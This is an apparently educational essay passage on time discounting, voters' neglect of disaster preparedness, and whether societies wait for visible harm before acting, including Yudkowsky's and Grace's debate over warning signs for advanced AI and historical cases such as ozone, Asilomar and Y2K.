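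The argument about ρ attracted the most attention, but the difference in ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. The rest comes from their assumptions about growth and about how much less a rich person gains from extra money than a poor person does. If Stern had used Nordhaus's ρ and kept his other numbers, the million would be worth about 63,000 today, still more than 13 times Nordhaus's figure.

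The growth term justifies discounting only if future people will be richer. If a disaster makes consumption shrink by 1% a year, with η at 2 and ρ at 0.1%, the discount rate r is −1.9%, and an extra unit of consumption is worth more later than now. A policymaker who uses a forecast of steady growth to discount the harm from such a disaster has assumed that it won't happen. The formula also applies only to small changes in consumption, so it can't measure the harm of extinction.

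Economists can use the Ramsey rule to check whether investors expect AI to transform the world. Faster growth would raise g, and a higher risk of extinction would raise ρ. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue from standard theory that either expectation should raise real interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Investors at the time do not seem to have seen the releases as signs of explosive growth or approaching extinction. However, many other things affect bond yields, and the result is weak evidence of what investors have come to believe since.

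### Whether later welfare counts for less

Uncertainty and growth can justify giving a future benefit less weight without implying that the people who receive it matter less. Pure time preference gives welfare less weight just because it comes later. Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" when one generation applies it to another, and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Three years earlier, he had told a Cambridge discussion society that the eventual cooling of the world hardly troubled him, because its present value at compound discount was almost nothing. Before Ramsey, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that from an impartial point of view, the date at which someone lives can't affect the value of her happiness. He made an exception for uncertainty about future benefits, including whether anyone will be alive to receive them.

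In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that at a constant discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He argued that the usual justifications for discounting, such as uncertainty and the greater wealth of later generations, only tend to go together with distance in time, so a policymaker should allow for each of them directly. If she is unsure whether buried nuclear waste will leak, she should use the probability of a leak, but the people it poisons in 500 years would suffer as much as people poisoned today.

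One objection to equal weights is that they require enormous sacrifices. Suppose a climate problem would lower everyone's annual consumption by 0.1%, starting in 200 years and lasting as long as humanity does. With Stern's ρ and η, preventing it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's consumption now. Nordhaus used an example like this against Stern, and the economist Partha Dasgupta made a similar point about saving. If capital earns 4%, then in a simple model with no other income, Stern's ρ and η imply that the present generation should save 97.5% of its income.

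A defender of equal weights can agree that this is too much saving and raise η instead of ρ. Later generations in the model are richer, so saving nearly everything for them takes from poorer people to give to richer ones. Raising η to 3 and leaving ρ at 0.1% lowers the saving rate to about a third, while a person's welfare still counts the same whenever she lives.

Counting every generation equally also creates a technical problem. If humanity could last forever, many different plans would have infinite total value, and a planner could not rank them by their totals. Any constant risk of extinction above zero solves this, as long as welfare per year stays within limits. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the weights on all future years add up to 1,000.

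People have special duties to those close to them, and most parents think it is acceptable to put their own children before strangers. This could justify giving the next generation more weight than a distant one. It doesn't justify a discount rate that keeps compounding, because someone born in 400 years is hardly more of a stranger than someone born in 300. Favouring one's own children also doesn't usually excuse seriously harming other people's.

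Parfit was more accepting of people discounting their own futures. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories and intentions, and that this connection weakens over decades. A 25-year-old who feels only loosely connected to herself at 75 may not be irrational to care less about that older self. But he thought great imprudence could then be morally wrong, because it resembles harming another person.

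A last defence of pure time preference is that a democratic government has no right to be more patient than its citizens. This argument is most convincing when the same citizens pay and benefit, as with a pension, and weaker when the harm falls on people who are too young to vote or not yet born. Present bias complicates the argument even for living voters, like the residents who always want the flood wall built next year.

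## How voters and governments treat costs now and benefits later

A government that builds flood defences spends voters' money years before most of them could notice a benefit, if they ever do. If voters treat public dangers the way savers treat old age and homeowners treat floods, politicians should gain little by preparing for disasters. Voters in American elections seem to reward spending after a disaster and ignore spending before one, which fits this prediction. But when researchers ask Americans directly, most say they would rather prepare.

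### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each vote. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control and hurricane planning. They tracked how support for the president's party changed within each county as spending there changed, allowing for national swings.

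When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. More preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government also favored relief, spending an average of $3.05 billion a year on it between 1985 and 2004, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

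Healy and Malhotra's tests give little support to impatience as the cause of what they call voter myopia. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over all three years. Voters didn't reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, or very large projects that should have been easier to notice. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments. Voters who notice a cheque but not a new drainage channel would produce these results even if they gave future benefits full weight.

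### How $1 of preparedness comes to save $15

Healy and Malhotra measured what voters were giving up by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the two previous election cycles. They estimated that 1% more preparedness spending reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving would be about $49.4 million. The extra 1% would cost $6.7 million, so each extra dollar spent would prevent about $7.37 in damage in a single four-year cycle.

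Flood defences last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles. They assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that defences lose 6% of their value a year. Over four years these compound to 1.17 × 1.26, or 1.474, so the total is

7.37/1.474 + 7.37/1.474² + 7.37/1.474³ + … = 7.37/0.474

or a little over $15.

The damage records cover only property and crops. Including deaths and injuries would probably make preparedness look better. But the $15 is an average over past projects, and a government that does the most urgent work first will save less with its next dollar. The calculation also applies the 0.105% to all the damage in the country, although only 35% of the county records show any preparedness spending, and a 1% increase on zero is still zero. That could make the figure too high. Statistical uncertainty about the 0.105% is enough on its own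 to put the figure anywhere from about $3 to $27. Even $3 would be a good return, so the case for more preparedness doesn't depend on the exact figure.

### What people say they want

Election returns show how people voted, which may differ from what they wanted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether the government should put preparedness (which they call prevention) or relief first. Sixty-nine percent chose preparedness and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose preparedness.

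These views were fairly hard to change. After reading nine reasons for preparedness, respondents rated the idea of putting it first at 0.80 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who had also read ten reasons for relief rated it at 0.72. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either preparedness or relief. Spending more on preparedness increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

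Respondents had first read that the government spends on preparedness "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works. People can also support something in a survey and reject it when they have to pay for it. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for real votes and found 11 preparedness measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures in a similar period. The sample is small, and legislatures probably choose moments when they expect to win, sometimes just after a disaster. Still, voters who cared only about relief would not have approved so many.

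Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found less enthusiasm for preparedness when people had to divide a fixed sum. They asked 2,618 Americans to split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness, far more than the roughly 3% that the federal government gave it between 1985 and 2010.

Living through a disaster made no clear difference to how people split the money, whether Bechtel and Mannino used people's own reports or official records of damage in their counties. This is surprising, because Gallagher found that more homeowners buy flood insurance after a flood. Perhaps people learn from a flood that they are at risk, but not that a levee would cost less than the repairs.

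To test this explanation, Bechtel and Mannino told a random subset of respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated about $5 million, or 12%, more to preparedness than those who were not told this, a modest increase given the size of the potential savings. The effect was larger among people who cared less about the environment.

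Another question was about a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million, on a river that floods about once every ten years. If it did so in every flood, it would save an average of $2 million a year. Yet more than 30% of people opposed the dam or were indifferent even when it cost only $2 million.

### Why support may not win votes

Both sets of findings can be true. In a hypothetical county of 1,000 voters, 690 would put preparedness first but choose a president based on the economy. If twenty households receive relief cheques after a storm and four grateful voters switch to the president's party, the election returns will show that relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't, while a survey will find a large majority for preparedness.

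Voters also have to know what the government has done. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents about each governor's spending, but in real life journalists are more likely to cover a rescue than a drainage project. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they couldn't test this directly, but they report one suggestive case. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran a well-liked programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, while the Democrats held the presidency, the change in their vote share was 1.9% higher in participating counties than elsewhere. However, the agency chose the communities, so other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

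Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about disaster relief than preparedness. When the researchers told voters what their state spent on each, voters on average wanted about six times as much of both. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief.

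When legislators underestimate how much voters value preparedness, the mistake can sustain itself. An official who expects no credit for preparing has little reason to publicise it, and voters can't reward work they haven't heard about. She may therefore be right that preparing won't help her win, even though her constituents want it.

### Doubt that the benefits will arrive

Voters give later benefits less weight. In a survey experiment, people preferred a reform that would take effect within five years to one that would take effect in 40. Jacobs and Matthews, who describe the experiment in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), attribute much of this preference to doubt that distant benefits will arrive.

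Even a perfectly patient voter can discount a future benefit heavily if she doubts that the government will deliver it. Suppose she thinks there is a 3% chance each year that the government will cancel a programme or spend its money on something else. A benefit due in 20 years has only a 54% chance of reaching anyone. If a law halved the yearly risk to 1.5%, the chance would rise to 74%. She is discounting for this yearly risk, known as a hazard rate, so a campaign urging her to think of the future would not address her doubt.

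Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that people's willingness to pay for public investments depends on whether institutions make the promised benefits credible. Their experiments varied which body would run a programme and whether it could divert the money to other purposes. People were more supportive when they trusted the body and when rules restricted how it could use the money. In a blog post about the research, Jacobs and Matthews conclude that taxpayers want "ironclad assurances" about how officials will use their money.

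Surveys of people's general trust in government give this account less support. Bechtel and Mannino found no clear link between political trust and support for preparedness, and Gilens and colleagues' respondents didn't consider the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But neither team varied which institution would deliver the benefits or how strictly rules would constrain it. The experiments that varied these features are better evidence, although they too relied on people's answers rather than actual payments.

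### How far ahead voters look

Voters' impatience also seems to matter less than many accounts of democracy assume. In a Finnish experiment, about 830 people chose between pairs of policies that differed in timing, cost and five other features. Benefits arriving in five to ten years were as popular as benefits within two years. A delay of 20 to 30 years reduced a policy's chance of being chosen by 3.7 percentage points, while a large tax increase reduced it by about 19. The effect of delay did not differ reliably between people with high and low political trust, which is another reason to be cautious about the trust explanation.

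In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) found stronger discounting in Britain. He asked 2,405 people to choose between policies that would save lives at different dates. Respondents aged 55 and over chose a policy that would save lives within 10 years 19 percentage points more often than one with a 50-year wait, and 32 points more often than one with a 100-year wait.

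Support did not drop sharply around the end of a normal lifespan, as it should have if people mainly wanted to be alive to enjoy the benefits. Among respondents aged 20 to 34, support fell by 4 points between a 50-year wait and a 65-year wait. It fell by 12 points between 65 and 100 years, even though most of them could expect to die before either wait ended.

Barnfield's respondents also much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. They were willing to wait for a large enough benefit, but this rules out only extreme impatience. Someone who valued lives 5% less for each year of delay would still value saving 100,000 lives in 100 years as much as saving about 590 today.

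The evidence from these studies is mixed on whether longer time horizons would change how people vote. In Barnfield's experiment, people who think a lot about the future discounted policy benefits about as much as those who don't, and parents about as much as non-parents. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, the most patient people allocated about $2 million more of the $100 million to preparedness than the least patient. Both results compare different people, so they can't show what would happen if the same person began to look further ahead.

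Patience is also hard to measure, because a person may discount a benefit for being late or for being uncertain. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* notes that the usual survey questions tend to mix the two. It adapts the convex time budget, in which people divide money between two dates, for large surveys.

### Consistent people in an inconsistent group

Policy can be unstable even if every voter is consistent and trusts the government completely. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine two people, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8 per day. Together they choose whatever maximizes their total utility. They are choosing between 10 units of utility each on one day and 15 each the next day.

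| When the 10 units would come | Total value of the 10 | Total value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 |

If the 10 units are available today, the pair take them. If the 10 units are available tomorrow, the pair plan to wait for the 15, but when tomorrow comes they take the 10. They switch even though Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15, because Patience has more influence over their plans than over their immediate choices.

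Jackson and Yariv prove that if members of a group have different discount factors, any fixed way of combining their preferences will be time-inconsistent, unless it ignores unanimous wishes or lets one member decide everything. Millner and Heal's solution avoids this by changing each member's influence over time. A group that adds up its members' utilities will be present-biased. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on day t is 1/(1 + t), which is Mazur's hyperbola with k equal to 1.

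In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to act as planners and choose payments for others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

Elections don't add up utilities, though. In a majority vote between the 10 and the 15, every consistent voter would vote the same way whenever the question came up, so the result would not reverse. Voting has a different weakness, which appears when there are more than two plans. Suppose three voters have yearly discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

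| Plan | Benefits this year, next year and the year after | Value to voter with δ = 0.5 | Value with δ = 0.7 | Value with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100 | 175 | 219 | 271 |
| B | 52, 240, 0 | 172 | 220 | 268 |
| C | 84, 124, 100 | 171 | 219.8 | 276.6 |

Plan A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Whichever plan the government adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others. Jackson and Yariv show that voting rules will produce such cycles if they follow voters' unanimous preferences and don't let one voter dictate the result, unless the range of possible plans is very narrow.

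Differences in patience probably explain little of the delay from one year to the next. For the pair with the shared fund, whose discount factors were 0.99 and 0.90 a year, the average weight falls by 5.5% in the first year and 5.3% in the second. The gap between those rates is so small that it would rarely make them postpone a project they had planned to start now. Their disagreement matters more for plans that span decades.

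### Reasons for delay that need no bias

A politician can have good reasons to put off preparation even if her voters are patient and well informed. If the chance of a flood is 1% a year, there is a 96% chance that none will happen during a four-year term. A mayor will probably face the voters before a flood wall has protected anyone or the lack of one has done any harm. If a flood comes and the wall holds, residents may never learn how much damage it prevented. Longer terms would help only a little with a danger this rare, because the chance of ten years without a flood is still 90%.

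The people who pay for a precaution are often different from those who benefit. Jacobs (2016) argues that long-term policy is partly a struggle over how to divide gains and losses between groups. Consider a safety rule that would cost 100 firms $1 million each and save 50 million people $10 each. The total benefit is five times the cost, but each firm could sensibly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars lobbying against it, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $10. People also press harder for disaster relief than for prevention, because flood victims know who they are, but nobody knows in advance whose house a levee will save. Gilens and colleagues suggest this is one reason governments neglect preparedness even though most people want it.

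When countries share a danger, each can gain by leaving the cost of protection to the others, which is called free-riding. Suppose each of ten equal countries can take a precaution that costs it 5 units and reduces the expected harm to every country by 1 unit. Each precaution is worth 10 units to the world but only 1 to the country that takes it. If all ten act, each comes out 5 units ahead, but any one of them would gain 4 more by dropping out. More patient voters would not change this, because the calculation already gives future harm its full weight. A country that expected to suffer more than half of the total harm could gain by acting alone, but the others would still have no reason to join.

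Countries may also fail to cooperate because they doubt that others will do their part. With some dangers, one careless country can harm everybody, so precautions may achieve nothing until all countries take them. If each of the ten countries must pay 5 units and gains 10 only when all the others pay too, each will want to pay as long as it is confident that the rest will. A treaty with reliable inspections might then be enough, whereas a treaty to stop free-riding would also have to make countries worse off staying out than joining.

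## Whether societies wait for visible harm before acting

Patient voters who trust their government may still fail to act on a danger, because nobody wants to be the first to treat an uncertain threat as real. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this reluctance will stop people from preparing for advanced AI in time. He made the argument in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay that MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.

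### The argument that no alarm will sound

Yudkowsky writes that when a sign of danger is ambiguous, nobody in a group wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking how the others are reacting. Everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. He adds that people who hesitate think they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are mostly afraid of looking foolish.

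Yudkowsky's second premise is that people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds because the alarm creates common knowledge: everyone knows that it is acceptable to leave, and knows that everyone else knows it too. They leave even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false.

The third premise is that no event will do this for AGI before it arrives. There will be many warning signs, but people will be able to dispute all of them. Experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. When a computer does something impressive, observers can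 decide that the task was easier than they had thought, as Yudkowsky largely did about chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

If all three premises hold, anyone who waits for an undeniable sign will start too late or never. Yudkowsky offers a test for people who say they are only waiting for better evidence. Someone who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by a certain date imagines that everyone else agrees and considers a particular precaution sensible at those odds. If the precaution then feels much easier to take, doubt about the date was not what held that person back.

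### The smoke-filled room

The argument is based on an experiment that Latane and Darley (1968) reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and some sat in groups of three real participants. They waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report the smoke.

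Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of real participants (38%). If each of the three people in a group had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a student who was alone, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

Afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog rather than a fire, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. Latane and Darley concluded that calm companions had changed how people interpreted the smoke. Yudkowsky puts more weight on fear of embarrassment. The difference matters because people who are hiding their fear need permission to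 act on it, while people who sincerely believe the smoke is harmless need better evidence.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers also suggests that embarrassment isn't the whole explanation. Participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. They were less likely to help if they thought other people could hear it too, even though those people couldn't see how they responded.

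The bystander effect has held up, though on average it is smaller than in the smoke-filled room experiment. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less when the situation looked dangerous. Fischer and colleagues think this is because people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. Groups should therefore be most passive when the signs of danger are ambiguous, as Yudkowsky expects them to be with AI. But nearly all this research is about strangers helping someone in a single emergency, while societies have years to discuss a warning.

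### Delay without impatience

The students in the smoke-filled room were not discounting the future, since a fire would have reached them within minutes. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance of a fire, in which she would lose 1,000 units of wellbeing if she stayed. Leaving would spare her an expected loss of 50 units, but she would suffer 60 units of embarrassment if she left alone, and none if everyone left together. She stays, even if everyone else has made the same calculation and would be willing to leave as a group. Giving the future more weight would not change her decision, but she would leave if she thought the chance of fire was 7%, or if one companion reduced her embarrassment below 50 units.

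Present bias can make people even less willing to act on a remote danger, because the embarrassment of acting comes now and the harm comes later. Suppose acting would cause a person 60 units of embarrassment, and she puts the chance of harm at 7%, which makes avoiding it worth 70 units. She would act if she had no present bias, but with a present-bias factor (β) of 0.7, avoiding the harm is worth only 49 units to her today, which is less than the embarrassment.

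Yudkowsky also describes a kind of procrastination that is much closer to leaving a pension form unfilled. In his institute's early days, people who said they would donate "next year" were often still saying so a year later. He expects the same of researchers who plan to work on AI safety once they understand AI better. They might keep putting it off even if nobody were watching, so his conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the smoke-filled room experiment.

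### Ignored alarms and gradual worry

Katja Grace (2021), who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thinks he is wrong about fire alarms, which people often ignore. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing, and the participants who sat with calm actors still stayed. When a Woolworths shop in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert she cites, diners who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them.

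Her examples are mostly anecdotes, but an experiment supports her. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm while participants were judging pairs of pictures. Half of the 150 participants were in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. The published odds imply that in the real room 17 of 25 people left when alone, 3 of 25 when with someone who ignored the alarm, and 23 of 25 when the other person left. Only a fifth of the people in the real room thought the alarm was part of the experiment.

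Both people in each pair could hear the alarm and knew that the other could too. If an alarm worked mainly by making it acceptable to leave, a single passive stranger should not have cancelled most of its effect. Twenty-three people left with a companion, which suggests that seeing someone else move first matters more.

Clear instructions also help. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes bus passengers who stayed seated as smoke surrounded them and a siren began. The first nine got up only after a recorded voice told them to leave, though the siren had been sounding for just 14 seconds by then. Alarms do get many people to move eventually. *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (Proulx, 1994) reports on filmed drills in four apartment buildings. Most residents who heard the alarm began to leave after about two and a half minutes,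 and the slowest took more than 24. But the residents had received a memo saying there would be a drill that week.

Grace thinks people usually respond to danger gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. Each expression of worry makes the next less embarrassing. She accepts that fear of judgement slows this process, and that it may not be good enough for AI. But she thinks people have options between acting before they are convinced and doing nothing until they die.

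How well this works can depend on small differences between groups, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. In a hall of 100 people, one person might leave unprompted, another once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on. The whole hall then empties without an alarm. But if the second person waits for two others to go first, only one person leaves, even though the other 99 are exactly as cautious as before. Grace's gradual process is therefore possible without a decisive moment, but nobody can count on it.

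Her objection weakens Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms more than his forecast about AI, because the signs of AGI could remain disputable however real alarms work. Whether that leads to inaction depends on whether societies need an undisputed sign before they act, and history offers some evidence on this.

### Four warnings and what people did about them

Grace mentions ozone depletion, genetic engineering and Covid-19 as dangers that people took seriously without one decisive moment. The year-2000 computer bug is another useful example because its date was known in advance.

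| Action | What people could see at the time | Who paid | Cheap substitute? | Fixed deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | A well-supported theory, but no observed ozone loss | Makers and buyers of sprays | Yes | No |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Severe thinning over Antarctica, cause still unproven | CFC producers, manufacturers and their customers | For some uses | No |
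| Pause in gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | No harm | The researchers | Partly, once they had safer methods | No |
| Year-2000 repairs, mostly in the late 1990s | Early failures and repeatable tests | Owners of the computers, including governments | No, but there were shortcuts | Yes |
| Pandemic preparation before 2020 | Smaller outbreaks | Mostly taxpayers | No single one | No |
| Response to Covid-19, 2020 | Rising deaths and full hospitals | Almost everyone | Not until vaccines arrived | No |

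In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. A 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all sprays. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to cheaper propellants such as butane.

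Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and progress slowed. Then in May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third each October. Governments had already signed a general treaty on ozone two months earlier. In September 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole. DuPont, the largest producer, had said a year earlier that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once the cause was clear, governments agreed in 1990 to phase the gases out. Visible damage seems to have strengthened action that had already begun.

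**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. For riskier work, scientists could use weakened bacteria that would not survive outside a laboratory.

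Nobody had been hurt. Grace believes concern spread gradually from a few worried scientists and met opposition until the end. But the group was small, most of its members depended on the same few funders, and they lost little more than time by waiting several months.

The year-2000 bug arose because many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, with little effect. Most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s, even though the deadline was known in advance. The US Department of Commerce estimated the cost to the United States at about $100 billion.

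Computer owners could test for the year 2000 problem themselves by setting a machine's clock forward. Some programs failed early because they handled future dates, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued after his tills crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. A company that repaired its own payroll software also got most of the benefit, so it had less reason to leave the work to others. Programmers saved money by changing old software to treat low two-digit years, such as 00, as dates in the 2000s instead of storing all four digits.

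Governments prepared for pandemics in bursts before 2020. In late 2005, after bird flu had killed dozens of people in Asia, the American president asked Congress for $7.1 billion and got most of it. During the 2009 flu pandemic, officials handed out about 85 million protective masks from the US national stockpile, and the government largely failed to replace them. South Korea did more after a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015. It changed the law so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and by late February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day for Covid-19.

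Once the harm from Covid-19 was visible, governments closed schools and businesses and paid for vaccines before anyone knew they would work. Lasting preparation for future pandemics has been harder to get. The White House proposed spending about $65 billion on it in 2021, but Congress funded little of the plan. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement but left the rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later negotiation.

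Societies do not always wait for visible harm or for everyone to agree. Grace points out that even in 2020, people never came close to agreeing on how careful to be, and governments acted anyway. This counts against the second half of Yudkowsky's argument, that people need common knowledge before they act. But early action came most easily when it required little sacrifice, when a small group could decide for itself, or when the people who made the sacrifice also benefited. Pandemic preparation had none of these advantages, and voters tend not to reward preparedness.

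Yudkowsky also doubts that a clear warning would help much. He thinks a society that has handled a danger badly in many ways at once won't handle it well after the next shock. The American record on pandemics fits this view better than South Korea's.

### Harms that never appear

When precautions work, the result can look just like a false alarm. January 2000 brought few serious computer failures, and many people decided that the bug had been a hoax. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was an even chance of serious trouble without repairs, and that repairs would prevent it 90% of the time. After a quiet January, she should still put the chance that the danger had been real at

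0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

The quiet January should hardly change her mind in either direction.

Italy and Russia started work on the Y2K bug late and spent far less on it than the United States did, yet they too had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that all of it was, because those countries relied less on old software, bought programs that others had already repaired, and could fix small faults as they appeared. The bug could also cause real harm. It led a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women.

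Scientists can make a better estimate for ozone because they understand the chemistry. In 2009 a team led by NASA researchers simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs, and two thirds of its ozone layer was gone by 2065. It is much less clear what the pause on recombinant DNA research prevented. No disaster followed when the American authorities relaxed the rules, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. The biologists acted before any harm was visible, but the danger they feared may not have existed.

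We can't estimate how often societies act in time from four hand-picked cases. People remember ozone and Asilomar partly because they were unusual. In 1924 five workers died after making a lead additive for petrol at a refinery in New Jersey, but the United States began to phase out the additive only in the 1970s. Someone who picked lead, asbestos and tobacco would conclude that societies ignore even visible harm for decades. Choosing so few cases at random would not help much. If societies had acted early in three of four randomly chosen cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

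### Alarms that people could build

Yudkowsky has since become less certain that no event will raise the alarm. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls it a hard question whether major events will make people more worried about AI. It argues that, either way, the world is unprepared to make full use of such events. Developers train AI systems without designing their inner workings, so after an accident nobody could fully explain what had gone wrong inside the system. That would be a serious disadvantage compared with ozone loss, whose cause scientists found within a few years.

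An accident might also prompt the wrong response. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an event serves as a warning shot only if it surprises people, they blame AI for it, and it turns them against further development. A cyberattack by an AI system could meet the first two conditions and still persuade governments to build more powerful AI for defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a research question what makes warnings lead to useful changes, based on past cases, and AI incidents and laws since 2025 have not settled it.

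Grace argues that people could build a fire alarm for AI, just as they build them for fires. They could choose a measurable danger sign in advance, agree on how to respond when it appears, and give some authority the power to enforce that response. People can write such a rule without looking frightened, because it concerns a future emergency, and those who later obey it can say they are only following the rule. The year-2000 bug came with a threshold of this kind, a date nobody could dispute.

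For AI, people would have to choose the threshold themselves, and a badly chosen one could do harm. *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* gives frequent drills and false alarms as one reason people ignore fire alarms. If an AI threshold triggered costly precautions several times and no danger followed, officials might stop responding to it, even if the precautions had worked.

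## Public concern and government action on AI risk

In September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). By December, governments had placed few binding limits on the companies building the most powerful systems. Perhaps the danger still feels too distant to justify much effort. If so, hearing that powerful AI will arrive soon should make people more worried and more willing to support action.

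### How much an earlier date should matter

At a modest discount rate, delay should have a fairly small effect on how much people care about a harm. With δ at 0.97, a harm 21 years away has a weight of 0.53, while the same harm two years away has a weight of 0.94, about 1.8 times as much. Present bias doesn't change this ratio. Only people with a high long-run discount rate or a steep hyperbolic curve should care much more about the nearer harm.

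| Discounting | Increase in weight when a harm moves from 21 years away to 2 | From 36 years away to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.97, with or without present bias | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
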